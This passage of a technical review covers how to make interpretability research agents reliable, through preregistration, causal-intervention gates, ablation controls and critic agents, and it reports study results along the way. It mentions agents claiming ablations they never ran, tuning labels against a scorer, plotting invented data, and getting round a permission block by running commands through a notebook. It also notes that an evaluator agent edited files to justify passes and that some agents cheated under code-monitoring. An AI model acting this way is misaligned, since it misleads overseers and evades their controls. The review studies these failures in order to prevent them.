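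None of these studies compares an interpretability agent with and without preregistration. HyVE writes validation plans, but Khan and colleagues did not test the effect of locking them. In the nearest case, an informal account called *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, one person trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, used activation patching to find candidate mechanisms, froze the list, and tested it on held-out examples. Some mechanisms that had looked convincing failed. This shows that the problem occurs in interpretability, but not how much freezing the list helped, because there was no comparison run.

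### Evidence from human research

Human researchers have used preregistration for much longer, with encouraging results. Vaccaro cites several studies that found smaller reported effects and more null results in preregistered research than in other research. One of them examined registered reports, which journals accept based on the research plan before anyone knows the results, and found a lower share of positive results than in ordinary papers.

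The size of the benefit is uncertain. Researchers choose which studies to register, and they may choose replications or risky ideas that would produce more null results anyway. Registered reports also remove the journal's preference for positive findings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the analysis in advance. A trial with agents could avoid both problems by randomly assigning components to a locked or an unlocked scaffold and reporting every result.

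People also depart from their plans. In the data that Alizadeh and colleagues used, 20 human teams ran on average 1.8 times as many statistical models as they had registered.

### Research that nobody can plan

The main objection is that a plan would stop the agent from following up on surprises. Gunsilius and colleagues grant that a fully specified analysis would avoid selection, but argue that it would sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. The objection is especially strong in interpretability. For example, nobody would have registered a hypothesis about informal French for a feature that seemed to be about troubleshooting.

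However, only the confirmatory phase has to be fixed in advance. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which only generate one, and disclose what they tried beforehand. An interpretability agent can likewise explore freely and label the results as exploratory. It needs a record only to present a finding as established.

In CONFIRM, an agent tested whether older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The scaffold withheld the claim because the version of the image-processing software varied with age and the plan hadn't adjusted for it. The agent proposed two valid revisions that included the software version, and both passed on the original data and then on data the scaffold had held back. But across a larger set of withheld claims, only 17% of the revisions that reached the held-back data passed there, so success during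 exploration was weak evidence.

Held-back data are often easier to obtain in interpretability than in brain imaging, because code can generate thousands of new sentences. The scaffold can prepare several batches that the agent cannot see and open a new one each time the agent revises its hypothesis. Fresh examples are scarcer for a feature that rarely activates, because the agent may use most of the known ones while exploring.

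The agent can still game a locked record by registering a test that it is almost certain to pass. A scaffold can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to record what each rival hypothesis predicts, or by having a second agent critique the plan before the first one opens the batch.

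## Requiring causal interventions and control conditions

An agent can state its prediction in advance and still collect the wrong kind of evidence. If the example head puts its largest weight on the previous token in 172 of 200 unseen sentences, it passes the attention test, but the target model may not use the head's output. To find out, the agent has to change that output and measure how the model's predictions change. A scaffold can enforce this by rejecting any claim about a component's role until the agent has intervened on the component. It can also require control conditions, because many ablations do some damage, and the agent needs to know how much to expect if its hypothesis is false.

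### How the gate works

Khan and colleagues' HyVE uses prompts to make an agent test its hypotheses with causal interventions. In the observation stage, the agent may not intervene and can only describe a model component's activity. It then states a hypothesis about what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later parts of the model. For validation, the agent must plan at least one causal intervention and state what result should follow if the hypothesis is right. After running the code, it must answer "support" or "refute", preferring "refute" if the result is ambiguous, and state which claim the result contradicts.

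This gate still has gaps. The agent itself judges whether the result supports its hypothesis, and if its code keeps failing, it has to judge from whatever evidence it has. If no hypothesis has survived by the iteration limit, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. A stricter scaffold would search the log for a completed run that changed the component's output and label the component "untested" if it found none.

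### What each control rules out

If the agent ablates the example head and the model gets worse at continuing repeated text, the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with several less interesting explanations.

| Control | What the agent runs | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random components | The same ablation on other heads, preferably from the same layer | Removing almost any head would do similar damage |
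| Irrelevant prompts | The same ablation on a task the hypothesis doesn't cover | The ablation damages the model in general |
| Counterfactual prompts | Activation patching from a prompt that differs only in the property the hypothesis names | The head matters, but because it carries some other information |
| Held-out prompts | The same ablation on prompts that played no part in choosing the head | The head looked important by luck |

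InterpAgent's matched negative inputs are a related control, but they test when a feature is active, not what it does.

Counterfactual prompts take the most thought to design. In the sequence A B C A B, the head's output at C should contain B, which the model later uses to predict C after the second B. If the agent patches in the head's output from A D C A B, where a different token precedes C, the model should be less likely to predict C. If it patches in the output from D B C A B, little should change, because the token before C is the same. If the head carried information about the whole sequence, the second patch would also change the prediction.

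Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied the other three controls to GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ablated each of the model's 144 heads on 100 examples, picked the five with the largest effects, and measured them again on 100 held-out examples. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five.

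The irrelevant prompts, which were simple addition questions, changed the conclusion. Ablating the five heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct answers to these questions, by about 0.27. The extra damage to copying was therefore only 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a rerun with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056. Huang concluded that the heads affect copying but that the evidence doesn't show a role specific to copying. An agent that had compared the five heads only with random heads might have called them copying heads.

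*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trains small models on mathematical data and interprets them to find conjectures. One of these models learned to choose valid moves in a problem about permutations. Replacing the outputs of four selected heads with their outputs from another problem shifted the model's preference towards the other problem's moves by 15.7 on a logarithmic scale. Doing the same with twenty random sets of four heads from the same layers shifted it by 4.1 on average, so an arbitrary choice of heads would produce about a quarter of the effect.

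### When an effect stands out

Suppose that ablating the example head lowers the model's output score by 0.8, while ablating random heads lowers it by 0.1 on average. Whether 0.8 is impressive depends on how much the random heads vary:

z = (0.8 − 0.1) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the random heads' effects. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the two cases compare as follows.

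| Standard deviation (s) | z | Share of random heads with an effect of 0.8 or more | Expected number among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 12% | 18 |

The head stands out if the standard deviation is 0.2, but if it is 0.6, a model the size of GPT-2 small would have about 18 heads with effects as large, and the agent would have no reason to single this one out.

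The agent must use the standard deviation of the individual heads' effects, not the standard error of their average. With 20 random heads and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√20 ≈ 0.13. Dividing by the standard error gives z ≈ 5.2, which would make an unremarkable head look exceptional.

The number of heads the agent tried matters, as it did with the 20 inert components. If the agent scanned all 144 heads and reported the largest effect, then with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that at least one ordinary head would reach 0.8 is about 3%, compared with the 0.02% in the table.

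Real effects are often not normal, since a few heads can matter far more than the rest. Huang therefore counted random draws directly:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random draws and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the candidate's. With 20 random heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the controls have to come from the same layer of GPT-2 small, only 11 other heads are available and the smallest possible value is 1/12, or about 0.083. A single head could then never pass at the 5% level, however important it was. Huang's set of five heads avoids this problem, because 10,164 other sets have the same number of heads in each layer.

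### HyVE with and without validation

Khan and colleagues used AgenticInterpBench, their benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components, to measure what validation adds. The agent is told where the circuit is and must explain it. For each component, the program behind the target model supplies a correct description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of a single token, or "aggregator" for one that summarises several positions. The researchers left out two IOI circuits because an agent might remember the published explanation.

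Two language models scored the agent's descriptions of the components and of the whole circuit's task, and the lower score counted. The version of HyVE without validation put its first hypothesis directly into the final description.

| Backbone | Task accuracy with / without validation | Component descriptions with / without | Plan soundness (0 to 2) | Successful code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
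| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.71 | 62% |

Validation raised task accuracy for all four backbones, by 7 percentage points on average. They gained about 3, 8, 12 and 1 correct circuits out of 84. A trial of this size can reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more, and only Gemini's gain of 12 circuits is that large, but it is encouraging that all four improved.

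The two backbones whose code ran most reliably gained the most. GPT-5.4 gained little despite sound plans, probably because so much of its code failed. Four backbones are too few to establish the pattern, but it is plausible because an experiment that crashes produces no evidence for correcting a hypothesis.

It is less clear that the interventions themselves produced the gain, because removing validation also removes computation and the chance to revise. When Khan and colleagues kept validation but dropped the observation stage, which contains no interventions, task accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Perhaps any additional stage of careful work helps about as much. A better comparison would replace the intervention with a second round of observation that used the same number of tokens.

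The case study of addition in Llama-3-8B shows that an agent can pass the gate and still be wrong. Gemini, which had gained most from validation on the benchmark, got only one of the ten descriptions fully right, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and eight for Claude. The last layer's MLP was especially easy to misinterpret. Under the logit lens, it gave the strongest signal for the correct answer of any MLP in the set, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

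### Correct answers without an intervention

Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy despite intervening in only 15 of 31 cases. This is less surprising given that the agent can use examples of the target model's inputs and outputs to identify the task. For example, if the input "c, x, a" gives "0, 1/2, 1/3", a reader can work out without looking inside the model that it reports the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE's prompt for the final summary instructs the agent to prioritise the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it found.

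Task accuracy therefore measures whether the agent understands the model's behaviour, which an agent can do without understanding the mechanism. Component descriptions are a better test, and HyVE did score higher on those. But a correct description may still be a good guess, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the evidence supports an explanation has to count the interventions separately.

In a comparison that Parkhamchuk and Payne posted on the forum LessWrong, an agent that could run causal interventions scored no higher at labeling features than Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi shows a language model some texts that activate a feature and asks for a description. The agent could also write texts designed to break its hypothesis, and could steer the target model by amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model wrote. On 27 features from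 Gemma-2-2B, the agent's labels scored 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8%, and each method had the best label for 13 features. Human experts, who could also test prompts and steer, scored 67.6% and had the best label for one.

All of these scores depend on how well a label predicts where a feature is active, and none measures the feature's effect on the model's output. A human expert found that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. A label based on that finding got 55% on one of the scores, while Delphi's description of the input text got 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by their effect on the output.

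The agent rarely used steering because the results did not raise its score. It had access to the scorer while it worked, and in one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points. It also lost track of early findings in long runs, so the tie with Delphi partly reflects these faults. Because steering was optional, the study can't show what a mandatory intervention would achieve. It does suggest that an agent may neglect interventions when the scaffold doesn't call for them and they don't raise its score.

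Zeng and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of intervention evidence. They gave two GPT-6.1 Sol agents 60 minutes each to study the model that chooses moves in the permutation problem. Both had the same tools and examples, but only one received results showing how patching each head changed the model's choice. Each agent had to pick the most influential of 19 sets of four heads and write a mathematical rule for finding valid moves.

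The agent with the patching results picked the most influential set of heads. The other had no basis for choosing and took the first set on the list, which happened to rank second. On 249 new pairs of problems, the first agent's rule solved both problems in 214 pairs, compared with 174 for the other. The difference in head selection was nearly guaranteed, because the ranking came from patching. The difference in the rules' performance is more interesting, but with one session per condition it could reflect ordinary variation between sessions.

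### Why a required test may be unsound

A plan can include a real intervention and still test only part of the hypothesis, as with the MLP that flagged spam keywords. In the model that reports the fraction of "x" tokens, an attention head averages a signal over all earlier positions. HyVE hypothesised that the head reads this signal from earlier positions and writes the running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with an average and measure how the model's answer changed. The answer would change whether the head weighs all earlier positions equally or attends mainly to the "x" positions, so the plan tests whether the head matters but not how it works. One final description of this head earned only partial credit because it wrongly stated that the head attends mainly to "x" positions.

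A scaffold could ask the agent to split its hypothesis into separate claims and, for each claim, propose an intervention whose result would differ if that claim alone were false. For this head, the agent could make attention equal across all earlier positions and check that the output stays the same. Grading such plans automatically is difficult, since even the two human raters in Khan and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about which plans were sound (kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

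The code may also fail. HyVE's agents often got array dimensions wrong, misused the supplied functions, or miscounted token positions because of the extra token at the start of each input. These errors tend to be detectable, which makes them less serious than code that runs normally but ablates the wrong thing.

Huang found an error in existing ablation code. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate one head, the code must set that head's slice to zero before the mixing. The faulty code did so afterwards, which removed part of every head's contribution. Its estimates of the heads' importance barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A scaffold can reduce the risk of such errors by supplying tested ablation functions. It can also require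 the agent to patch a component's output with itself, which should change nothing.

Accuracy can fail to show the effect of a correct ablation. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, its accuracy was 99.5%, and an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can change in both cases.

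The type of ablation matters too. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never encountered in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of information. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points to related findings that patching can produce an apparent effect by activating a normally dormant pathway, and that a circuit's measured faithfulness to the full model depends on the ablation method.

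### Backup components

Ablating a component may have little effect because another component can do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found only partial compensation for many heads in later layers, so ablating those heads usually still had a small effect.

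In the Llama-3-8B circuit, three heads can carry the third number to the position where the model gives its answer. Khan and colleagues ablated them in sequence.

| Already ablated | Ablated next | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Main head | 100% | 75% |
| Nothing | First backup | 100% | 98% |
| Main head | First backup | 75% | 41% |
| Main head and first backup | Second backup | 41% | 12% |

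The first backup seems almost irrelevant on its own, but it accounts for 33 points of accuracy once the main head is removed. In one run of HyVE with Claude, the agent worked out the role of the second backup. It first proposed that this head was the main carrier of the third number, but rejected that hypothesis when ablating the head alone did not lower accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup, ablated it together with the other two, and saw the further drop. The gate helped because the agent treated the missing effect as a reason to revise its hypothesis, not as proof that the head did nothing.

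An agent can't try every combination of heads, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and far more sets of three. But all three heads in the Llama circuit attended mostly to the third number, so an agent could start with heads that have similar attention patterns.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before anyone ablates anything. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and weakened the main neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it at once. If later parts of the model switched on only after the signal disappeared, their contributions would stay level and then jump. For 68 of the 81 parts tested, the contribution instead changed roughly in a straight line:

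contribution = own part + γ × strength of the main signal.

When γ is negative, the part is a counterweight that opposes the signal in the normal model. Suppose the main signal adds 5 to the score and a counterweight, which scales with the signal, subtracts 2. Ablating the source of the signal removes both, so the score falls by only 3. The agent would underestimate the source's direct contribution and could mistake the counterweight for a backup that became active after the ablation. Testing several strengths helps distinguish the two. The straight line held only within the range of signals that the models normally produce, and mainly on one task, although seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit also followed it.

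### Causal scrubbing and formal tests

Researchers developed stricter standards for causal claims before agents began doing interpretability research. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a whole explanation at once.

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and links each step to a part of the model.
2. For each part that the explanation calls important, the method replaces its activation with one from another input on which the corresponding step gives the same result.
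3. For each part that the explanation calls unimportant, it substitutes the activation from a random input.
4. It does this throughout the model and measures how much of the original performance remains.

Suppose the agent claims that the example head passes on only whether the previous token is a name. The method may then replace the head's output after "Maria" with its output after "Peter". If the model can no longer continue the repeated text, the explanation has left out an important detail, which is the name itself. Substituting activations from real inputs also avoids the unnatural states that zero ablation can create.

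Causal scrubbing is better at finding details missing from an explanation than unnecessary ones. If the agent claims that an attention head's output depends on the previous token and the length of the sentence, the method will swap outputs only between sentences that match in both, so the explanation passes even if length is irrelevant. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. A scaffold could partly address this by also testing a simpler version of the claim. If the head's outputs remain interchangeable when only the previous token matches, the agent should drop the part about length.

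Few explanations fully meet this standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models designed to have simpler circuits, and even those circuits were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. The researchers relied on mean ablation, an easier test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A gate that required a perfect score would therefore reject almost every explanation.

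Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues offer an adjustable alternative in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Their sufficiency test keeps the proposed circuit, patches everything outside it, and checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. The circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 sampled random circuits before a researcher can claim with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits. The researcher can make the test harder by using larger random circuits. A partial necessity test instead removes the proposed circuit and checks whether this does more damage than removing a random one.

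It is useful to ablate both the selected components and everything else, because the two tests can give different impressions. When Zeng and colleagues ablated their four selected heads, the model still solved both problems in 215 of 249 pairs, but it did so in only 80 pairs when they ablated all the other heads instead. The four heads have an unusually large influence for their number, but they are far from the whole mechanism.

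Shi and colleagues also wrote three stricter tests of whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates all task-relevant information, and whether every connection in it is needed. Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the induction circuit passed two, a circuit for completing code documentation passed one, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful.

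With one patching method, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. A large drop after ablation can therefore be partly an artefact of the method, and an agent shouldn't pass the gate on that evidence alone. Haklay and colleagues graded their agent partly against the published accounts of these two tasks, so a gate that required the strictest tests would reject circuits that researchers use to grade agents.

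## Critic agents that check the investigator's work

A scaffold can use a simple rule to check that the agent ran an intervention, but not that the intervention tested the hypothesis or that the code ablated the right thing. Those judgements require reading the plan and the code, a task the scaffold can give to a second model instance, the critic agent. A critic is useful if it catches errors the investigator missed without rejecting much sound work.

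### Four designs

| Design | What the critic sees | What it can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | The hypothesis, the planned test and the code, but no results | Approve the plan or return it with objections | The critic, if the scaffold blocks the run until it approves |
| Live critic | The transcript so far, including each tool call | Warn the investigator or stop an action | The critic if it can stop actions, otherwise the investigator |
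| Red-team agent | The claim and the target model, with the same tools as the investigator | Run its own experiments to find cases that break the claim | A fixed rule, such as whether the failure recurs on new prompts |
| Review after a run | The explanation, code, logs and results | Send the work back with objections, or rerun parts of it | The critic or a person, up to a limit on the number of rounds |

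Suppose the investigator claims that the example head attends to the previous token and that the model uses the head's output to continue repeated text. A plan critic could object that ablating the head on ten template sentences would hurt performance under almost any hypothesis. A live critic could interrupt when the code zeroes the head's output at the wrong point in the attention layer. A red-team agent would search for sentences in which the head attends somewhere else. A reviewer could send the explanation back because it mentions an ablation that the investigator never ran.

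If the investigator has the final word, it can dismiss a good objection, as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent dismissed its own doubt about its data, but giving the critic the final word lets its mistaken objections block sound claims. A scaffold can settle some disputes by requiring the critic to name an experiment that would test each objection, and then running that experiment.

### Plan review and live critics in practice

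*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives a detailed example of plan review from outside interpretability. It describes agents that look for training methods to make small models less deceptive, less sycophantic and so on. Before each training run, the agent writes a short paper describing its method, and the scaffold freezes the text before any result exists.

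One monitor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8 like the agents, checks the code against rules about where the training data may come from. Another compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the code does anything materially different, or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covers only that exact code, so any edit requires a new review. The evaluator does not score a method without approval. An interpretability critic could compare code with a preregistered plan in the same way.

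After the runs, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most cases, because attempts to cheat still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

These monitors enforce rules, and a benchmark score then shows whether the method worked. A critic of interpretability claims has the harder task of judging whether the evidence supports the explanation. Chen and colleagues don't measure how much the monitors help. Their ablations removed the agents' shared forum, the literature review or internet access, but none removed the monitors.

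Live critics can also damage a run by interrupting it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it rated a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. Interrupting runs based on these predictions still did not improve success, and for some models it greatly reduced it.

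In an invented example, an agent would succeed in 70 of 100 runs without a critic. The critic interrupts 27 of the 30 runs that would have failed and only 7 of the 70 that would have succeeded. If the interruptions rescue 3 of the 27 and derail 4 of the 7, the agent succeeds in 69 runs instead of 70. In the study, even perfect predictions would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents handled mid-run corrections badly.

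The study measured failed tasks, not false conclusions, so its figures may not carry over to interpretability. They are still a reason to have a live critic interrupt only for errors that would make the rest of the run worthless, such as invented data, and save smaller objections for the end.

### Goodfire's critics for Scribe

Goodfire's research agent, Scribe, works in a notebook that keeps code, results and comments together. An agent writing software can run tests to see whether the program works, but research usually has no equivalent check. Goodfire found that its agents' optimism took three forms.

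| Behaviour | Example | What a critic needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcutting | The agent can't download a dataset, so it draws a figure of the trend it would expect | The code and the source of the data |
| Favourable presentation of weak results, which Goodfire calls p-hacking | The agent calls an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or stresses the one input in 100 that gave a positive result | All the results, including those missing from the write-up |
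| Taking bugs for discoveries, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing | The agent accepts 100% accuracy that came from an error | The code, and ideally a rerun with a control |

The last column is an inference from the examples, not part of Goodfire's account. It suggests that a critic that reads only the final write-up would miss much of this behaviour.

Goodfire built three critics in response. One reviews the output after an experiment and points out errors and weaknesses in the method. Another watches for shortcuts during the run and intervenes through hooks, which are code that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. The third is a copilot that a researcher can consult in a separate chat about a session in progress. In one session, GPT-5 read the transcript and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

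Goodfire gives examples of these critics at work but doesn't report how often their objections were right, how many errors they missed, or whether they improved the final conclusions.

It also reports that when permission settings stopped agents from installing software through their usual command tool, some realised they could run the same command through the notebook. A live critic that monitors only one tool would miss this workaround.

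### MechEvalAgent

MechEvalAgent, the evaluator in *The Story is Not the Science*, is a set of agents built on Claude Code that work through a pass/fail checklist. The 30 research outputs it evaluated were ten attempts by agents to replicate known results, ten investigations by agents of open questions, and ten projects by human researchers.

| Check | What MechEvalAgent does |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the conclusions with the recorded results and the code with the plan, and looks at effect sizes, justifications and statistical uncertainty |
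| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then has a fresh agent repeat the work from the plan and code without seeing the report. Another agent compares the two sets of results |
| Generalisability | Tests whether the finding holds on a new model and on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task |

More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many of the reproducibility failures were ordinary coding errors, some of which the agents fixed a few steps later. Other failures undermined the agents' conclusions. One agent replicating the IOI circuit wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. Another proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

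In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025), one of MechEvalAgent's developers, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. Other agents claimed causal validation but used checks that were not causal. In one IOI-style task, the "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had received.

Human experts applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these, missed 20, and reported 51 that the experts had not. If all 51 were real, it found 118 of 138 failures (86%) and the experts found 63%. At worst, all 51 were false alarms, and 43% of the failures it reported were wrong. The experts rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most of the extra failures were real, but the experts also co-wrote the study.

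The researchers' rule for combining repeated evaluations also favoured finding more failures. They ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, so false alarms could accumulate. When they changed the rule so that at least two runs had to fail an item, agreement with the experts rose from a little over 80% to 89%.

The evaluator did much better when it could both read and run the code. One version saw only the report, and another saw the code but could not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, and both marked too many items as failed. A critic with too little information can therefore reject sound work.

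Even the full version missed some errors. In a study of how models process several languages, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as if it applied to the whole task. A human expert noticed that the figure came from a single translation exercise.

MechEvalAgent was sometimes too lenient as well. In early runs it occasionally played down negative evidence or edited the research files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade such edits. The researchers restricted its file access, which is a sensible precaution for any critic that can run code.

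Its replication and generalisability checks are the nearest example here to a red-team agent, because they involve new experiments. But a red-team agent would look for cases where a finding fails, while the generalisability check is biased towards confirming it. A finding passes if it holds for at least one example on a new model, and the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

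The red-team agent would also need a rule for deciding which failures matter. If the best possible description of the example head is wrong for 10% of sentences, an agent that tries 50 random sentences will find at least one counterexample with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%, even though no better description exists. The red-team agent should therefore name a type of sentence that breaks the claim, such as sentences longer than 20 tokens, and the scaffold should test new sentences of that type.

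The study evaluated finished research and did not send any of it back for revision, so it doesn't show whether agents reach better conclusions after criticism. Tan acknowledges that his team does not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

### What a critic's error rates imply

Suppose an investigator makes 100 claims, of which 40 are wrong, and the critic mistakenly rejects 20% of the correct ones. The critic then accepts 48 of the 60 correct claims, and the share of accepted claims that are correct depends on how many of the 40 wrong ones it rejects.

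| Wrong claims the critic catches | Wrong claims accepted | Sound claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 60% | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| 30% | 28 | 48 | 37% |
| 20% | 32 | 48 | 40% |

In general,

share wrong = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

where w is the share of claims that are wrong at the start, c is the share of wrong claims the critic catches, and f is the share of sound claims it rejects. The critic improves the accepted claims only if c is greater than f.

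The 30% row shows what might happen if the critic shares the investigator's blind spots. The critic still removes 12 sound claims, but it lowers the share of errors by only 3 points instead of 15.

Shared blind spots also limit the benefit of adding critics. Suppose an investigator makes 100 claims, 40 of them wrong, and a critic catches 60% of the wrong claims but also rejects 20% of the sound ones. With one such critic, 25% of the accepted claims are wrong. If a second critic with the same error rates must also approve each claim, and the two make their mistakes independently, about 6 wrong claims and 38 sound ones survive, so 14% of the accepted claims are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 25%.

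Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same reasoning to define verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

In the example, the gain is 75% − 60% = 15 points for the better critic and about 3 points for the one with shared blind spots. The expected gains are the same if the investigator keeps redoing rejected work until the critic accepts it, provided each attempt starts fresh and has the same chance of being right. An investigator that has read the objections might do better by fixing the error, or worse by rewording the claim until the critic accepts it.

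### Checking one's own work

The critic that takes the fewest resources is the investigator itself. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, though earlier work had shown that models could improve code when they saw the results of running it. Later studies separate two possible causes of this failure. The model may be lenient towards text it has just written, or it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error. Giving the work to the same model in a new session can fix the leniency but not the lack of knowledge.

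Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured leniency by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own answer rather than made by the user. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but 28% of the time when the error is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-source models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%, so these models could often correct the error but didn't do so without the added word.

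But those errors were mostly planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. In the example above, a critic that caught 10% of wrong claims and still rejected 20% of sound ones would be worse than no critic, because 43% of the accepted claims would be wrong.

More recent models are also lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to fix software problems and then rated whether it was correct. Their ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) when the code appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in its next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, mainly because it overrated faulty code.

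The bias came from the layout of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues also found much less bias when models judged code they had not written, so testing a self-critic on others' work can make it look better than it will be when it checks its own.

A smaller experiment found less benefit from a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of objections that are right with the share of errors found. Review in a new session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which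 was not statistically significantly different from the new session's score.

In the first version, Song reported a clear advantage over that single review, but the advantage disappeared after Song averaged several runs and excluded one with unreliable records. Even in a new session, the model found only 27% of the planted errors. About two thirds of its objections did not match any planted error, though some of those may have been about other real flaws.

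These studies reach different conclusions about how much a new session helps, perhaps because their tasks and models differ. A new session is a sensible default because it is easy to set up and removes a known source of leniency, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the model has in every session.

### Critics from another model family

A critic from a different developer might not share that misunderstanding. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Models were more useful for checking answers from other model families than for checking their own or those of closely related models, and checking helped less as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

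Part of the reason may be that some models already check their own answers, so another check by the same model had less to add. Qwen3 models showed signs of self-checking in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Critics were most useful on mathematical and logical problems. That is mildly encouraging for using critics to find errors in experiment code, but less so for using them to judge what a component does.

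*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same 30 pieces, added models from OpenAI and Google as reviewers. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The errors found by Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 41%, compared with 52% for separate Claude sessions.

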